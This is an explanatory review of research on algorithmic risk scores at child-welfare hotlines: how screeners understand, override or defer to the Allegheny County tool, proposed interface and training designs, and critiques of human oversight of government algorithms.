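Effects can also fade. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limit, teams could see the score only in morning meetings. They compared morning and afternoon decisions using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and assign more of the others to a less intrusive track. The effects were modest and weakened over time. A 17-month trial may therefore overstate a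 county's gains over several years, although harm fell by similar amounts in the first three quarters of the Colorado trial.

### When the model can read the file

Much of the workers' advantage at the hotline comes from words the model never receives. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the text of incoming reports did not reach the state's servers, so the developers could not have used it. A model that used case notes or call transcripts would move part of Z, the information only workers have, into X, the model's inputs.

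Early attempts to predict outcomes from case notes had limited success. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) analysed notes on 277 families at a Midwestern agency that helps parents get their children back. The study used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to reduce the notes to 19 topics, and then tried to predict which families would reunite. The best model built on these topics identified 35.7 percent of the families that did not reunite, compared with 16.7 percent for the best model built on standard risk questionnaires.

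The published error rates imply that the notes' apparent advantage rests on only a few families, five out of 14 against one out of six. The topic-based model also wrongly predicted failure for 23 percent of the families that did reunite. Moon and colleagues concluded that notes are better for understanding a case than for predicting its outcome. However, their method was a weak test of how useful text can be, because a topic model ignores word order and so cannot distinguish a note that the mother hit her boyfriend from a note that he hit her.

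*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) combined large language models with topic models and found that this could bring out details of a family's situation that may help workers decide. But the case file has limits. The same study found that the goals of a case change over time, so measuring progress against the written service plan can mislead. At a hotline, the worker also decides what to ask and what to write down. A transcript would remove the worker's choice about what to write down, but not about what to ask, unless the model could also suggest questions during the call.

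Grimon and Mills instead argue that keeping the current allegation out of the model may have helped in their trial, because workers knew that assessing it was their job. They may be right, but the trial did not test a model with access to the allegation, so it cannot show that leaving it out was better. Withholding useful facts from a model makes sense only if workers use them better than the model would.

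A more accurate model would also leave workers less room for error. Suppose that using the transcript raises the number of correct scores from 70 in 100 to 90. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a worker who still overrides 20 scores cannot improve on the model, because even correcting all ten of its mistakes would introduce ten new ones. To do better, workers would have to override the model less often, mostly when they know something that isn't in the file.

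## What kind of decision support do Zhu and her colleagues argue for?

Workers have to know what a score includes if they are to override it only when they know something it leaves out. Most of the hotline staff in Allegheny County didn't know what their tool's score included. The tool's designers and administrators had deliberately told them little about the model, because they worried that screeners would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted. The county published the model's documentation online, but Kawakami and colleagues found that few workers could recall anyone telling them which records the model used or how much each one counted.

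### Learning by guessing

Workers studied the tool themselves. Some screeners bet informally on what score a family would get. Others ran the tool twice on the same report, once without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records changed the result.

They learned a good deal this way, and most of the factors they named, such as earlier reports and the child's age, were in the model. But one supervisor interviewed in 2021 thought receiving public assistance helped raise scores, although the model had stopped using benefits records in 2018. A supervisor who discounts a high score for that reason is correcting a mistake the model no longer makes. A screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new ones to an existing report and saw the score rise.

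Workers also believed that larger families got higher scores. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the model gives the number of children a negative weight. But the screen shows only the highest score in the household, so the workers may have been right about the scores they saw.

Not telling workers how the score was calculated did not reliably prevent gaming either. One worker who thought that allegation types affected the score described holding back when entering them, to avoid raising the score unfairly.

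### Pressure to agree

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but in some months they felt they had overridden too many. Some said they occasionally accepted a high score against their own judgment, and one supervisor explained that nobody wanted to be accused of not using the tool. A count of overrides doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones, so a worker can satisfy the analysts by making fewer of either kind.

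Investigators exerted the opposite pressure, and neither pressure depends on how much danger the child is in. Some investigators complained to a supervisor about reports that the supervisor had screened in only because of the first pressure. The researchers watched the same supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13, partly to spare the investigators the work.

The designers hoped that requiring workers to write down their reasons for an override would make them reflect and would expose errors in the tool. Workers found this tedious and rarely received a useful reply. The replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some of those explanations may well have been correct, given the workers' mistakes about the model. But some workers stopped sending comments, which means they won't report real errors either.

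### The argument for a different design

The group's case for redesigning the tool begins with what workers learn from the phone call. To use that information well, workers have to know what the score already reflects, or they may count the same fact twice. They also have to be free to act on it, because even someone who understands the model perfectly may agree with a bad score to avoid trouble. An agency that wants good overrides therefore has to change the software, the training and the management rules together, since better explanations will achieve little if analysts still treat a high override rate as misconduct.

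The tool is also supposed to make up for workers' weaknesses. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. One screener gave it more weight when a caller complained about a dirty house, because personal values might distort a judgment about cleanliness.

Cheng and colleagues strongly advise against fully automating decisions like these, because workers' disagreements with the score narrowed the racial gap. They also urge caution about "soft" automation, such as the mandatory screen-in, which leaves the final decision to a person but makes disagreement harder.

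The smaller gap only weakly supports this warning, since workers could have produced it without picking the right families. The interviews support the warning better, because workers described accepting high scores to avoid paperwork and suspicion. A county that considers missed harm much worse than a needless investigation could still defend asking for stronger evidence before a screen-out. But paperwork is a crude way to do this, because it deters a tired supervisor whether their reason for the screen-out is good or poor.

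Kawakami and colleagues argue that the agency and its workers should agree on how much authority the score has and design measures of good decisions together. They also suggest that a model could learn from overrides that many workers make in the same way. This would add some of the workers' knowledge to the model, but also their shared mistakes. If every supervisor discounted scores for families on public assistance, a model trained on their overrides would learn to do the same.

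### Ten ideas for the screen

The group took ten ideas for a new interface to the hotline, in the same two visits as the observations. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, describe how they discussed these with 12 screeners and supervisors, using sketches for seven of them. Not every worker saw every idea. For five of the ideas, the paper reports how many workers expected them to help:

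| Idea | What the tool would do | Expected it to help at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Worker control | Let the worker add or remove facts and people, then recalculate the score | 8 of 8 |
| Factors the worker may have missed | Point out what the model used when the worker disagrees with it | 6 of 7 |
| Factors used and not used | List what drove the score beside what the model could not consider | 6 of 8 |
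| Similar past cases | Show what happened to families with similar records | 6 of 9 |
| Feedback on decisions | Show workers the outcomes of their own past cases | 4 of 6 |

The most popular idea, worker control, came from a screener who wanted to remove factors from the score and see the result. Workers wanted to exclude dead relatives and fathers who had not seen the child for years. To guard against misuse, they proposed that the supervisor see both the original and adjusted scores and that the worker explain the change in writing.

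The adjusted score can mislead, though. One supervisor wanted the score to account for the fact that a father who went to jail ten years ago had since become a "productive citizen". The supervisor needs the risk for children whose fathers went to jail and then changed, but removing the jail record gives the risk for children whose fathers have no such record. The two are equal only if a reformed father is as safe as one who never went to jail. The model's original estimate averages over fathers who changed and fathers who did not, so the right answer is probably below that estimate but may be above the adjusted one. Removing a father who has no contact with the child is easier to justify, because his record has little to do with the child's safety at home.

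Workers preferred a warning that a case was unusual or that data were missing to a curve showing the range of scores a family might have received. Some said they would just read the score at its peak. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioral health problems who had received all their treatment in another county. The tool had none of those records and gave a low score, but staff screened the report in. A warning about missing records would have shown the worker where to look, though one supervisor said anyone reading the report could spot such gaps unaided.

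The paper's title comes from a supervisor's reaction to the similar cases: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) met the same resistance when they showed screeners a timeline of similar families. The screeners feared the timeline would lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the researchers left it out of the decision tool. County officials thought it could still help them investigate odd predictions afterwards.

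Kawakami and colleagues note that any statistical risk score is based on comparisons with similar families. A worker who accepts the score but rejects the list of similar cases is objecting to seeing the comparison, or perhaps to the few crude facts used to make the list. Workers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display would improve decisions. The researchers built no working prototypes and did not test whether any of the ideas changed a decision, though they say such a test would be crucial.

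Feedback divided the workers for a different reason. One screener wanted to make it a contest for best worker. Two others did not want to know the outcomes and feared managers would use the figures against them. A supervisor suggested counting only new reports and placements within 90 days, because later ones often have causes that nobody at the hotline could foresee, such as a single mother's death. That would be fairer to workers but would also hide any slow-building harm they had missed.

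### Can people learn when to disagree?

Of its proposals, the group has tested training most directly. Most research measures "appropriate reliance", or whether people follow a model when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. That requires a known right answer, which a hotline rarely has. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), by Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues including Zhu and Holstein, proposes a standard based on how people reach a decision. It defines "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that only the person has.

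Zhu and her colleagues tested this approach in a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening child maltreatment reports with a model's help. The novices could practise faster than on the job, and their mistakes harmed nobody. They came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers, and their written explanations drew on the story of each case, which the model did not have.

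This is encouraging if experienced workers disagree for good reasons, but the experiment could not establish that they do. Novices who learned to imitate them might pick up their habits, such as a readiness to screen reports in, along with any real skill.

Learning about a model's weaknesses can also make people trust it less without making them better at judging it. Gaole He (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people debug an AI system, hoping this would teach them when to rely on it. In an experiment with 234 participants, they relied on the system less afterwards, but not more appropriately. One possible reason is that they saw its failures too early.

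Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, without Zhu, ran the most direct test of telling people what a model lacks. They asked people to predict house prices with a model's help, and used prompts to draw their attention to information the model didn't have. House prices have a right answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. The prompts changed how people combined the model's estimate with other information, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effect varied with how much people already knew about the subject.

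The result suggests that reminding people what a model lacks is not enough to improve their decisions. A novice given such a reminder may put too much weight on whatever comes to mind. Hotline workers differ from these participants because they do the task every day and some hold specific false beliefs about the tool. Correcting the belief about public assistance might improve their decisions even if a general reminder would not, but nobody has tested this at a hotline.

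### Changing the recommendations instead

McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), start from the recommendation rather than the worker's understanding. For each case, they compare what a person would decide with a given recommendation and without one. A recommendation is worth giving only if it improves the decision. The best system for a hotline might therefore give no score for reports that workers already judge well, even if its prediction would be accurate. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, likewise argues that the value of an AI system depends on how people combine its predictions with their own checks and analysis.

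This approach doesn't require workers to understand the model, but its designers have to know how workers respond to it. They also need outcomes to judge which responses were improvements, and they can observe only one outcome for each family reported to a hotline. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrated their method with an online experiment that simulated hiring. In a real office, responses would shift as workers learned that the absence of a recommendation was also information.

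### Should the tool exist at all?

Critics object that human oversight can make a bad tool look acceptable. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms reliably, so rules requiring oversight give a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a faulty tool and let its workers take the blame. Cheng and colleagues reply that the evidence varies by setting, and cite Allegheny County as a case where discretion narrowed a racial gap. That is a fair answer to the claim that discretion always widens such gaps, but not to the claim that workers miss the tool's mistakes.

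The group accepts much of Green's point and gives a better answer in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2023). Amanda Coston, Kawakami, Zhu and colleagues take the idea of validity from the social sciences, where it concerns whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. Before building anything, an agency would use their questions to examine whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. For the AFST, the agency would have to ask whether foster care placement is a good enough measure of harm, and whether data on investigated children can support predictions about children who were not investigated. The questions give an agency a reason to stop before it has spent money and trained staff, but they don't set a standard for good enough, so an agency determined to build a tool could answer them all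 and carry on.

Families might not want a prediction even if it is valid. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Zhu and colleagues held seven design workshops with 35 people who worked in the child welfare system or had been affected by it. Participants worried that predictive models would worsen existing problems, and some of their suggestions used little or no technology. Designing for worker discretion does little to address this concern, because it gives more power to the agency's staff, whom families may trust no more than they trust the score.

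One reply is that someone at the hotline must still decide which reports to investigate, and the Colorado trial suggests that giving workers a score can reduce harm to children, so removing it could leave more children harmed. But the trial only compared workers with and without a score, and didn't test other uses of the same money. Thirty-five workshop participants can't speak for all affected families either, though they can raise options that an agency hadn't considered. J. Khadijah Abdurahman goes further and argues that debating whether the AFST is fair ignores the structural problems behind it. Cheng and colleagues concede that their study leaves out this wider context, but still think it is worth measuring the tool's effects.

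### Why agencies keep building the same tools

Because of these objections, the group shifted its attention from the tools' interfaces to the people who choose the tools. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2023), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, with Zhu as last author, used interviews to study how power relations shape agencies' decisions about designing and using AI.

*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (2026), by Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, including Zhu and Holstein, offers a broader explanation, focused on occupations long dismissed as "women's work", such as social work, school teaching and home health care. When people underrate the skill in such jobs, they overestimate how easily a machine could do them. They then design and evaluate tools without drawing on what workers know, and the tools bring workers little benefit. The tools also make the workers' skill harder to see, so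 people make the same mistake in the next project.

In this account, better explanations and training cannot solve the problem alone, because an agency that undervalues its workers will not ask what they need explained. The hotline fits this pattern in some ways, such as in the replies telling workers why the score was right. But Allegheny County also had evidence against its workers' judgment, because they had investigated many low-risk families before the tool arrived. A county could doubt its screeners on that evidence without undervaluing social work. The paper bases its explanation on existing research on AI in these occupations, and does not test whether agencies that value their workers more get better tools.
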